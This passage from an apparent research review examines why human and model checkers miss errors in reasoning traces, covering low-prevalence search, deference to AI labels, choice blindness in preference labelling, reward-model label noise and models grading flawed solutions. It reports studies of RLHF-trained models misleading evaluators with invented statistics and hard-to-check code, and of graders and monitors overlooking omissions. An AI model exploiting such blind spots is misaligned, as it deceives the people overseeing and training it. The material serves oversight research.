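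Longer experience may not help much either. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 experienced reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. According to the summary in *Peer Review*, no identifiable type of formal training or experience predicted performance. However, Schroter and colleagues cite earlier observational research that linked extended training in epidemiology and statistics to better reviewing. This evidence is weaker than that from the planted-error trials because editors' ratings cover more than error detection.

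### Mathematicians reading proofs

A mathematical proof resembles a reasoning trace more than a medical paper does, because each line is supposed to follow from what came before. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of undergraduates and research mathematicians as they judged whether short arguments were valid proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features. The mathematicians shifted their gaze back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock interpreted as an effort to work out the unstated reason one line follows from another.

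Readers discover that there is no such reason by looking for it. But an expert who looks may supply the missing justification without noticing and so overlook the omission, much as language models restored deleted phrases to software definitions.

Mathematicians often say they first skim a proof to get its overall structure. Inglis and Alcock saw little sign of this in mathematicians' eye movements, but Weber and Mejía-Ramos disputed their interpretation in a published reply.

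The mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether even these short proofs were valid. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus. Opinions differed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Most of those who accepted it kept their verdict after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised, which suggests that they had a different standard of proof and had not simply overlooked the problem. Expert graders of a reasoning trace could likewise disagree because their standards differ, in which case asking them to look again would not resolve the disagreement.

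Mathematicians also check different lines in different ways. *How Mathematicians Determine If an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (Weber, 2008) observed eight mathematicians, who sometimes constructed a rigorous argument for a doubtful step and sometimes reasoned informally or tested the claim on examples. Examples can show that a claim is plausible or false, but they cannot show that the proof justifies it, so a true but unsupported step can survive this kind of check.

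Mathematicians checked a proof differently depending on whether a student or another mathematician had written it. *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, 2009) reports experiments in which an eminent mathematician's name could make an argument more persuasive to both students and researchers. Relying on an author's good record is reasonable when time is short, but it doesn't protect against that author's occasional mistakes.

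### Rare targets

Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial knew they were in a study, and every paper they received was badly flawed. By contrast, most of the bags and scans that airport screeners and radiologists check contain nothing dangerous. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) first tested how rare targets affect visual search, in which people look for a target among other items. When targets appeared in 1% of displays instead of 50%, people missed 30% of them instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

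Even trained professionals can miss targets more often when the targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found this effect in radiologists and American airport screeners. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

The best evidence on why people miss rare targets comes from *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026). It used 62 comparisons from 29 publications to compare searches in which 1–30% of displays contained a target with searches in which 40–60% did. People missed more targets when they were rare, mainly because they became less ready to report one. Their criterion, or threshold for reporting a target, shifted by 1.80 standard deviations towards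 saying that nothing was there, while their sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). Observers' expertise did not reliably change either result.

The size of the threshold shift is less certain. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers publish their most striking results. Caruso and colleagues also excluded more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the data were incomplete.

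A threshold shift can still have serious consequences, especially for subtle errors. Suppose searchers initially miss 7% of targets, as Wolfe and colleagues found, and also raise false alarms on 7% of empty displays. Their d′ is then about 2.95. If misses rise to 30% while d′ stays the same, false alarms must fall to about 0.8%. The last column applies the same two thresholds to subtler targets, with an invented d′ of 1.5.

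| Targets | False alarms | Conspicuous targets found | Subtle targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 7% | 93% | 51% |
| Rare | 0.8% | 70% | 18% |

At the higher threshold, the searcher misses a quarter of the conspicuous targets they would have found at the lower one, and nearly two-thirds of the subtle ones. The total number of mistakes can still fall, because nearly all the mistakes at the lower threshold are false alarms. Among 10,000 displays of which 1% contain a conspicuous target, the total would fall from 700 to little more than 100. Raising the threshold is sensible if a miss is no worse than a false alarm, which is rarely true of cancers or weapons.

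Some misses occur because the searcher never looks at the target. The main theory of the effect includes a second threshold for how long people search before giving up. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage-screening research, reports that people look at fewer objects when targets are rare. Eye-tracking studies of radiologists attribute more than a third of missed cancers to incomplete search, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. Stopping early can reduce both hits and false alarms, so it may look like a change of criterion in the simple signal-detection calculation. But asking people to flag weaker evidence will not help them find targets in parts of a scan they never inspected.

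Caruso and colleagues found a larger threshold shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which may teach people to expect nothing. In some classification tasks without feedback, the opposite happens, and people start counting milder cases as examples of a category that has become rare. Studies of cancer-cell identification and road hazards found the usual low-prevalence effect only with feedback.

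This makes the direction of the effect harder to predict for someone reading reasoning traces. A reader who never learns which traces were flawed might keep a fairly steady threshold or begin flagging trivial faults. A reader who investigates every alarm and finds most of them false is more like the participants who received feedback. The Moses experiments provide some direct evidence from reading, since people caught more distorted questions when distortions were more common.

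Getting people to detect more rare targets without increasing false alarms has proved difficult. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven manipulations, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare ones, but they also increased false alarms.

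### Teachers reviewing marks from people and from AI

In visual search, the searcher may never see the evidence, but in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made it about as plain as possible. They tested whether the supposed source of a mistake affects how fully experts correct it. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece reviewed one student exercise in their subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system.

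The researchers also randomised the direction of the error. A list beside the exercise stated which of five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested mark was too harsh. Others saw one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggested mark was too lenient. Teachers then gave the mark they thought the work deserved.

The outcome was the "grading fairness gap", the absolute difference in points between the teacher's mark and the fair one. With a fair mark of 8, a teacher who left the harsh mark at 5 had a gap of 3, and one who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1.

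| Suggested mark | Average gap, human label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The headline figure, a gap 22% larger with the AI label, applies only to harsh marks. It is the difference of 0.30 points, adjusted for teachers' subjects, counties and other characteristics, divided by the average gap of 1.38 points in the human-label group. Without the adjustment, the difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%.

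The 22% is based on how far teachers' marks were from the fair mark, not on how many teachers missed or corrected the error. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) nevertheless describes teachers as less likely to correct a harsh mark when it had an AI label. With either label, the average gap was only about half of the 3 points that would have remained if every teacher had kept the suggested mark.

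There was no detectable difference for lenient marks, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A separate test found a statistically significant difference between the effects for harsh and lenient marks. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they saw it as competent and responsible. That explanation is doubtful because teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's in both scenarios, and gave these ratings only after choosing their marks.

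The experiment shows that an AI label can make experts correct some errors less fully even when the relevant facts are in front of them. It does not test whether teachers can find subtle errors, because the list showed which answers were right, and teachers needed only to add up the marks and be willing to overrule the suggestion. If an error were subtler, the same deference could add to a failure to notice it.

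Doctors showed a related reluctance to abandon an AI system's advice. In experiments that DHInsights reports, an AI system misclassified how sensitive fictitious patients were to a treatment. The doctors could learn from the outcomes that the classification was wrong, but they still judged an ineffective treatment to have some effect. They did about as well as lay people had in an earlier study by the same researchers. The experiments did not include a comparison with labels from a human, so they do not show that the doctors trusted the AI more than they would have trusted a colleague.

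### Differences between these tasks and reading traces

Peer reviewers look for weaknesses in a study's design and often cannot inspect its data or repeat it. Someone reading a reasoning trace can often redo a calculation or compare a figure with the problem, so the reviewers' hit rate of roughly 30% cannot be used to estimate how well a trace checker would do. Checking a mathematical proof is more similar to checking a trace because both tasks depend on whether each step follows. But mathematicians write proofs for readers who can fill routine gaps, while a trace may contain steps that the model later abandons.

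Scans also differ from traces in that a threat in one corner of a bag reveals little about the objects elsewhere, while an error in a trace can alter every later step. This gives a reader several chances to notice the error if its consequences look strange, but it doesn't help when a flawed trace still reaches the right answer, or when a plausible substitution leads smoothly to a plausible result. The threshold shift is more likely to carry over to traces than the amount of incomplete search, because it concerns the decision to report an error and does not depend on the material being visual.

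In people, the shift could build up over a day of reading mostly sound traces. A model monitor that reads each trace separately, with no record of earlier ones, cannot get used to sound traces this way. Its threshold depends on its training and instructions, so it could still be biased against flagging if most of its training examples were sound. Teachers' deference to an AI label is also specific to one audience at one time. A human grader who knows that a model wrote a trace may defer to it or distrust it, depending on what they expect from models.

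## Experiments on people who read and rate AI output

Several recent experiments have directly tested how people check a model's reasoning, a task that peer review, baggage screening and marking only resemble. They asked people to find errors in traces, work out which steps led to which, or choose the better of two model answers. Most of the experiments used online workers or students, who have less training than professional reviewers but are similar to many of the people developers pay to rate model output.

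### Omissions, contradictions and fabrications

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues tested whether readers notice flaws in a model's moral reasoning. Each of 800 American online workers saw one picture, a short description of a social situation, a reasoning trace and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The trace was either sound or contained a planted omission, contradiction or fabrication. Participants said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

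The 400 situations came from a benchmark that labels each one acceptable or unacceptable. Every situation appeared once with a verdict that matched the label and once with the opposite verdict. To create an omission, the researchers had a model score how much the verdict depended on each sentence, then removed an important sentence and edited the remaining text to hide the gap.

| Trace | Readers who reported an error | d′ | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust in system (1–7) |
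|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Fabrication | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The d′ values, calculated from the reported rates, show that readers were only about half as sensitive to omissions as to the other errors. A difference in threshold cannot explain this, because readers did not know which kind of error to expect, and all three kinds share the same false-alarm rate. This is better evidence that omissions are hard to catch than the study of software definitions, which was less controlled. The fabrications were also meant to be plausible, so the difference is not simply that omissions were subtle and fabrications were absurd.

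Six models that can read images had the same difficulty, catching 30–68% of the omissions, 70–94% of the contradictions and 50–88% of the fabrications, depending on the model. Three were small open models. The other three were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced.

Asking a model several times helped less than it would have if the attempts were independent. In a smaller test with five attempts at each trace, the checker caught 28.4% of omissions per attempt on average. It caught 42% of them at least once, but independent attempts would have caught about 81%. This suggests that the checker mostly missed the same omissions each time, although Park and colleagues call its detection of omissions unstable.

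Omissions also seem to be the most common error that models make unprompted. The six models wrote traces for 200 situations, and GPT-5.2 classified the errors it found. Omissions were the largest category for every model, at roughly 56–68%. These percentages are more likely shares of the errors than of all traces, despite the paper's description, because in a separate check GPT-5.2 found an error of any kind in only 23% of its own traces.

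Some of those errors may not be real. The classification prompt also flagged 20% of traces the researchers knew to be sound, although a review of a sample by two annotators found 92% agreement. Omissions are plausibly common in practice, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that readers fail to report them.

### Steps too obvious to state

Park and colleagues acknowledge that readers may have noticed the missing steps but considered them too obvious to need stating, which could account for some of the low detection rate. People often leave out such premises. For example, anyone who hears that Socrates is mortal because he is human can fill in that humans are mortal, and would not call the argument flawed.

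Some evidence counts against this. The researchers removed only sentences that mattered to the verdict, and omissions still predicted misplaced trust when they excluded borderline cases. But a premise can be both important and obvious. If the verdict is that someone was wrong to kick a dog, it depends on the fact that kicks hurt dogs, which few readers need to be told. The picture may also have supplied some of the missing details.

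The wording of the question is another problem, because a reader could notice a missing step and still say it was not "a factual or logical error". When a model judge's prompt defined a missing step as an error, the judge caught far more omissions without raising more false alarms. The annotators who checked the sound traces for errors knew this definition, but even they disagreed mainly about borderline omissions.

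However, readers did not treat all the gaps as harmless. They reported errors two and a half times as often when a step was missing as when the trace was sound, and their average trust was 0.37 points lower. A direct test would ask people who reported no error to state the missing step and say whether the verdict depended on it. Until someone runs that test, the 39.4% is best understood as the share of readers who objected to an incomplete trace, though more may have noticed the gap.

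### Correct verdicts and confident wording

The main results combine traces that reached the benchmark's verdict with traces that reached the opposite one. Separating the two groups shows how a trace's conclusion affected readers' judgement of its steps.

| Trace | Errors reported, verdict matches label | d′ | Errors reported, verdict contradicts label | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | – | 27% | – |
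| Omission | 31% | 1.3 | 48% | 0.6 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 1.9 | 82% | 1.5 |
| Fabrication | 51% | 1.8 | 78% | 1.4 |

Readers caught fewer errors of every kind when the verdict was right. They also raised far fewer false alarms, so their sensitivity, or ability to tell flawed steps from sound ones, was no lower. This supports the prediction that readers miss more errors in steps that lead to a conclusion they expect, apparently because they become less willing to object.

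The d′ values are less certain than the hit rates. Each cell contains only about 100 readers, so the 4% false-alarm rate represents about four people. The 27% rate may also include some reasonable objections, because a reader who is sure a verdict is wrong has reason to think some step is wrong too. That would make the values in the last column too low.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the traces with words such as "might" or "definitely". Readers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged traces, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while agreement and trust barely changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses error detection, especially for omissions. But the three rates appear to include sound traces, since they average 46%, close to the 48% average for all four kinds of trace and well below the 58% average for flawed ones. Part of the drop could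 therefore be fewer false alarms, and it is unclear from these rates whether confident wording made readers worse at noticing errors or only less willing to report them.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) report in *Plausibility as Failure* that people evaluating chatbot answers relied more on surface cues as tasks became denser. The researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring method between rounds, so task density may not have been the cause.

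Readers who missed a planted error responded much as if the trace had been sound. Their average ratings were 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, compared with 3.30 and 1.99 among those who reported an error. Noticing a flaw probably lowers trust, but lower trust also leads readers to report flaws. The experiment varied the verdicts independently of the flaws, and a wrong verdict made readers report more errors.

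In 27.5% of cases with an omission, the reader missed it and gave a rating of at least 5 out of 7 for agreement or trust. The rate was 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for fabrications. Omissions led to more misplaced reliance mainly because more people missed them. Of the readers who missed an omission, 45% gave a high rating, compared with 47% for contradictions and 39% for fabrications. An appendix to the paper gives different rates for omissions, 42% with correct verdicts and 35% with incorrect ones, which cannot average to 27.5%. If the appendix is right, readers who missed an omission were also more likely to rely on the trace than readers who missed other kinds of error.

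### Where readers look for the error

A person who reports an error must still find the faulty step before anyone can correct it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested whether the format of a trace makes the faulty step easier to find. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats, and the researchers planted one wrong calculation or premise in some of the solutions. Fifty people from university classes then looked for errors.

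| Format | Flawed traces flagged | Sound traces flagged | Flawed traces with the right step named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 88% |
| A series of sub-questions | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 73% |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 65% |
| Direct answer, with no request for reasoning | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 58% |
| A plan, then its execution | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 50% |
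| A general template applied to the problem | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 44% |

The last column counts all flawed traces. Lim and colleagues report higher percentages, from 52% to 96%, because they include only cases where the participant picked out a step.

Participants flagged 94% of flawed traces and 14% of sound ones, for a d′ of about 2.6. They did far better than the readers of moral reasoning, with almost the same false-alarm rate. The traces averaged fewer than four steps, and most errors were in arithmetic or logic problems that a participant could work through. Each participant also saw the same problem in all six formats, some of them sound, so a wrong figure could stand out against the other five versions, which people who check traces rarely have.

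Participants usually noticed when a trace contained an error, whatever its format, but they often blamed the wrong step. Locating the error was easiest in plain step-by-step reasoning and much harder when the trace began with a plan or template. This may be because a plan and its execution describe the same step twice, so a reader can see that something is wrong without knowing where.

Lim and colleagues emphasise that the formats people preferred were not the best ones for checking. The format with a plan was the favourite, with 13 of 50 votes, but its errors were among the hardest to locate. The sub-question format fits this account less well, because participants most often chose it as the easiest for locating errors and it came second in practice. Lim and colleagues also stress the sub-question format's high false-alarm rate, but the difference between 5 of 24 and 2 of 26 could easily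 be chance. None of the planted errors was an omission, and because the flawed traces came from only nine problems, a few awkwardly placed errors could have affected a whole format's results.

A reader who is short of time will probably check the steps that seem to matter most to what follows. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well people can identify those steps. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had written for simple arithmetic problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

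Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a sentence from a reasoning trace and four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced it. A hint showed how the later sentence would begin without the influential one. Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. Technical education, familiarity with reasoning traces and time spent on a question made no detectable difference to accuracy.

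Pooling people's answers helped only a little. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the popular choice was right 40% of the time, or 42% according to the paper's abstract. Participants' accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's. The Qwen3 figure is below chance, which suggests that something in those traces led participants to choose sentences that had no influence.

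One problem asks how far James runs if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The trace restates the problem and later says, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that influenced this statement was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though the restatement would be a natural guess.

The same example shows why this kind of influence differs from logical support. After the researchers deleted the restatement of a sprint's length, the model could still find the length in the original problem, so the deletion may not have changed anything. Deleting the remark about breaking the problem down may have changed what the model wrote next without changing how it solved the problem. Checking the arithmetic means judging whether each step follows from the facts, and this experiment does not show that people are bad at that.

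The result matters more to someone investigating why a model behaved as it did. If an agent deletes a file it should have kept, a reader may examine the sentence that looks like the reason and overlook the one that changed what the agent did. Reading more carefully would not help, because the reader would be studying the wrong sentence more closely.

### Choice blindness

In the original 2005 choice-blindness experiment, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had people choose between photographs of two faces, secretly switched the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches as they happened, and some gave detailed reasons for choices they had not made.

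Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the experiment to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that relies on people's preferences between model answers. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers. For four of those pairs, they next saw a page showing the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and were asked to justify the choice. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

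Many of the other 182 cases were not clear instances of blindness. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote in the justification that the answer shown was not the one they had chosen.

| What the justification did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that the answer was the wrong one | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the substituted answer | 42 | 21.0% |
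| Gave only vague praise | 71 | 35.5% |

People who described their original choice may have written from memory without reading the page. Others may have noticed the swap and said nothing, since nine participants who never objected during the task described it in a questionnaire afterwards. Only the 42 cases in the third row clearly show people defending an answer they had rejected.

One of those cases also involved a factual error. The participant had preferred an explanation that Lucifer's title "morning star" comes from the planet Venus. The substituted answer called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant, who had to write a justification, praised it as specific and accurate without checking the claim.

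Participants may have had weak preferences to begin with, since they agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, not much better than guessing. This low agreement is a more direct sign of unreliable labels than the missed swaps, because in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the answers after the choice. The experiment shows that a written justification is poor evidence that a grader read the text carefully, but it does not show that 91% of human preference labels are wrong.

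Wu also tested fifteen models as judges. After a model had chosen between two answers and explained its choice, the experimenter calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

The mistake was fairly easy to notice because each model's original choice and explanation were still in the conversation. In another version, where the models had given their choices without reasons, acceptance of the experimenter's claim rose significantly for four of the fifteen models, with the largest increase in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still corrected the experimenter almost every time, and one became less likely to accept the claim. Wu concludes that some models were matching the claim against their earlier wording, while others returned to the answers themselves. The paper's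 abstract describes a surge in blindness from near zero to over 50% but omits that only some models showed an increase.

Acceptance was far higher, with a median of 91.4% across thirteen models, when the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but said the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider. This is a different failure from choice blindness, because a model can remember its choice and still give in. Wu also reports that models accepted false claims more often when their initial preference was weak. However, Wu measured strength by whether the model had agreed with the human label, and a model can be very sure of an answer that people disliked.

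### How wrong labels affect a reward model

Developers often use human preferences to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score so that further training can proceed without a person rating every answer. Wu's reward models used the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

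Wu trained two small reward models on 160,800 preferences, with between none and half of the labels reversed at random. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in one model, and reversing 32.6% halved it in the other. Accuracy hardly changed at first. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%. Wu therefore argues that measuring accuracy, the standard test, would not reveal the damage.

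Part of this effect follows from the formula. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, which corresponds to a gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Reversing 22% of the labels at random would reduce the apparent preference for A to about 67% and roughly halve the gap, to 0.70. A would still score higher than B, so the reward model would rank the two correctly, but with less confidence.

Another test gives better evidence of harm. For each of 200 prompts, a language model generated 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Wu then scored the selected answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. Their advantage over randomly chosen answers shrank as more labels were wrong, and disappeared when half of them were. The corrupted reward models still gave their selected answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so anyone relying on those scores would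 have thought the answers were improving.

Which labels were wrong also mattered. Reversing the 30% of labels where the answers had the closest scores nearly destroyed the reward model's ability to tell good answers from bad ones, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Two answers that differ only by a subtle error are likely to have close scores. Graders who overlook the error may also repeatedly prefer whichever answer sounds better. More labels would average out random mistakes, but not a shared preference for flawed answers that sound good.

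### Training on what people approve

If graders reward answers with errors they miss, training could teach a model to make its errors harder to see. In 2024, the leading evidence for this came from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then compared how often people accepted wrong answers before and after the training. Readers had three minutes to check each answer, and programmers had ten minutes to check each program.

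| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model for general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models' answers little or no more accurate, but people approved of them more often. The trained models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and supported them with invented statistics or selective quotations. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's faulty programs typically failed the first. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's output than on the original model's, but still made more mistakes.

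Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They fixed the bugs in one of the three experiments, reran it and found no evidence for the original claim. They did not rerun the other two, so those results are doubtful but not refuted.

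Even without any bugs, the programming experiment had a weakness, because its training reward came from passing the two simplest tests for each problem rather than from human approval. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because their evaluators also relied on simple tests. It did correlate with the evaluators' verdicts about as well as those verdicts correlated with each other. But a model that learns to pass easy tests will naturally produce faulty programs that pass them. This is a danger when graders check only simple cases, but it is not evidence that ordinary preference training teaches a model to deceive people.

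Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the broader argument that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) separately gives that argument some support. In its tests, RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. In simulated marketplace conversations, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which is the use of true statements to create a false impression. The study shows that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together, but it measured the language of the answers and does not establish that people became worse at finding errors in them.

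## Flaws planted in solutions for models to grade

A model that can solve a problem can grade someone else's solution by working out the answer and checking whether the solution ends with the same one. This shortcut fails when flawed reasoning leads to a correct answer. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a large test from such cases and gave it to nine reasoning models and 195 people. They then examined the internal workings of several open models to find out why models failed the test.

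### Right answers with damaged reasoning

The Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning set contains 1,001 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school arithmetic to competition questions. Every solution ends in the right answer, but the researchers damaged the reasoning in one of four ways and checked each result by hand. The examples below damage a solution to the notebook problem in the same ways. In that problem, 12 notebooks at £4 each cost £41 after a 25% discount and £5 for delivery.

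| Flaw | What changes | Notebook example | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | The question loses a fact that the solution still uses | The question no longer mentions delivery, but the solution adds £5 for it | 258 |
| Missing step | The solution loses an essential step | The solution goes straight from £48 to a total of £41 | 228 |
| Shuffled steps | The steps appear in random order | The solution adds £5 to £36 before working out the £36 | 259 |
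| Circular reasoning | A model rewrites the solution to assert the answer in academic language | The total must be £41 because only £41 is consistent with the shop's prices | 256 |

A missing premise is closer to a fabrication than to an omission, because the reader sees a solution that uses a figure with no stated source.

In most grading tests, the flawed solutions have wrong answers, so a grader could get a perfect score by solving each problem and comparing answers. In this set, even the flawed solutions have right answers, so the same grader would give every solution full marks and score zero.

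In two control sets, the reasoning and the answer match as usual, with 861 sound solutions that reach the right answer and 861 flawed ones that reach a wrong answer. Graders gave each solution 0 to 3 points, and any score below 3 counted as flagging a flaw, even if the grader hadn't found the planted one.

### Results for nine models

All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They gave full marks to between 90.5% and 96.6% of the sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. When the reasoning was damaged but the answer was right, OpenAI's o1 flagged only 25.2% of solutions and GPT-5 flagged 51.6%. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 83.4%. The models wrote more text when grading these solutions than when solving the problems, so the failures don't seem to come from a lack of effort.

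Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to answer confirmation bias, in which a grader judges reasoning to be sound because its final answer is correct. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests model judges for a catalogue of biases, including a similar one called "fallacy oversight".

The drop alone does not prove that the right answers caused it, because the sets also contain different flaws. The wrong-answer solutions have arithmetic slips, wrong formulas and misread questions, which may be easier to notice than a missing step. The researchers did rule out writing style as the cause. They generated 240 wrong-answer solutions that imitated the originals, and five models flagged between 88.8% and 99.6% of them.

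Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, came closer to separating the answer from the flaw. They used equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, where x = −6, and planted a wrong step such as 2x = −10 instead of 2x = −12. In some solutions the error led to a wrong answer, x = −5. In others they restored the correct answer, so the solution jumped from 2x = −10 to x = −6. They also wrote valid solutions that took an unusual route, such as first doubling both sides.

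| Model and form of solution | Sound solutions rejected | Flawed, wrong answer: flagged | Flawed, right answer: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B, standard | 1.7% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| GPT-oss-20B, unusual | 75.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, standard | 6.1% | 82.5% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, unusual | 83.9% | 68.1% | 73.9% |

In standard solutions, restoring the right answer did not make either model miss more errors, so a correct answer does not hide every kind of flaw. However, restoring the answer also creates a second error, because 2x = −10 does not give x = −6.

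With unusual solutions, both models rejected sound reasoning more often than flawed reasoning. A third model, Phi-4-Reasoning, rejected 85.3% of the sound solutions. Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that the models were comparing solutions with a familiar template instead of checking whether each line followed from the ones before. This resembles the partial matching that explains the Moses illusion, except that here a poor match led the models to reject sound reasoning. A grader that works this way would probably also accept a flawed step that looks familiar.

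Flaws can be easier to catch when a sound solution is available for comparison. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed models two solutions to a problem about an image. Both had the right answer, but one contained a planted flaw. GPT-5 chose the sound solution about 97% of the time when the flaw was a logical fallacy or a misreading of the image, and 82% of the time when it was an incidental slip such as a miscopied symbol. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 did much better here than in the study by Sun and colleagues, but the problems and flaws were different, so the format may not be the reason.

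In the main study, which tested four kinds of flaws, the models caught most of the circular reasoning, but many struggled with shuffled steps. All nine did poorly on missing steps, as expected if omissions are the hardest errors to catch. They also missed more flaws in harder problems.

### Models trained to check each step

Sun and colleagues found that process reward models failed in similar ways, even though these models are trained specifically to score the individual steps of a solution. The researchers suggest that the training labels are a cause.

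Hand-labeling steps is expensive, so developers often have a model continue a partial solution several times and label the last step as good if the attempts tend to reach the right answer. A strong model can reach the right answer even when an earlier step is missing or out of place, so flawed reasoning gets labeled as good. The process reward model then learns to accept it, even though it never solves the problem itself. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require comparing models trained on these labels with otherwise similar models trained on human labels.

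### A circular solution that GPT-6 Astra accepted

In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. Trucks are a third of the total, so a correct solution divides 60 by 3 to get 20.

The circular solution instead justifies 20 with an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and "Law of Categorical Consistency", without showing how to find it. Its argument is that 20 is the only whole number that completes the set of 60 when doubled to represent cars, and that any other number of trucks would make this a different collection.

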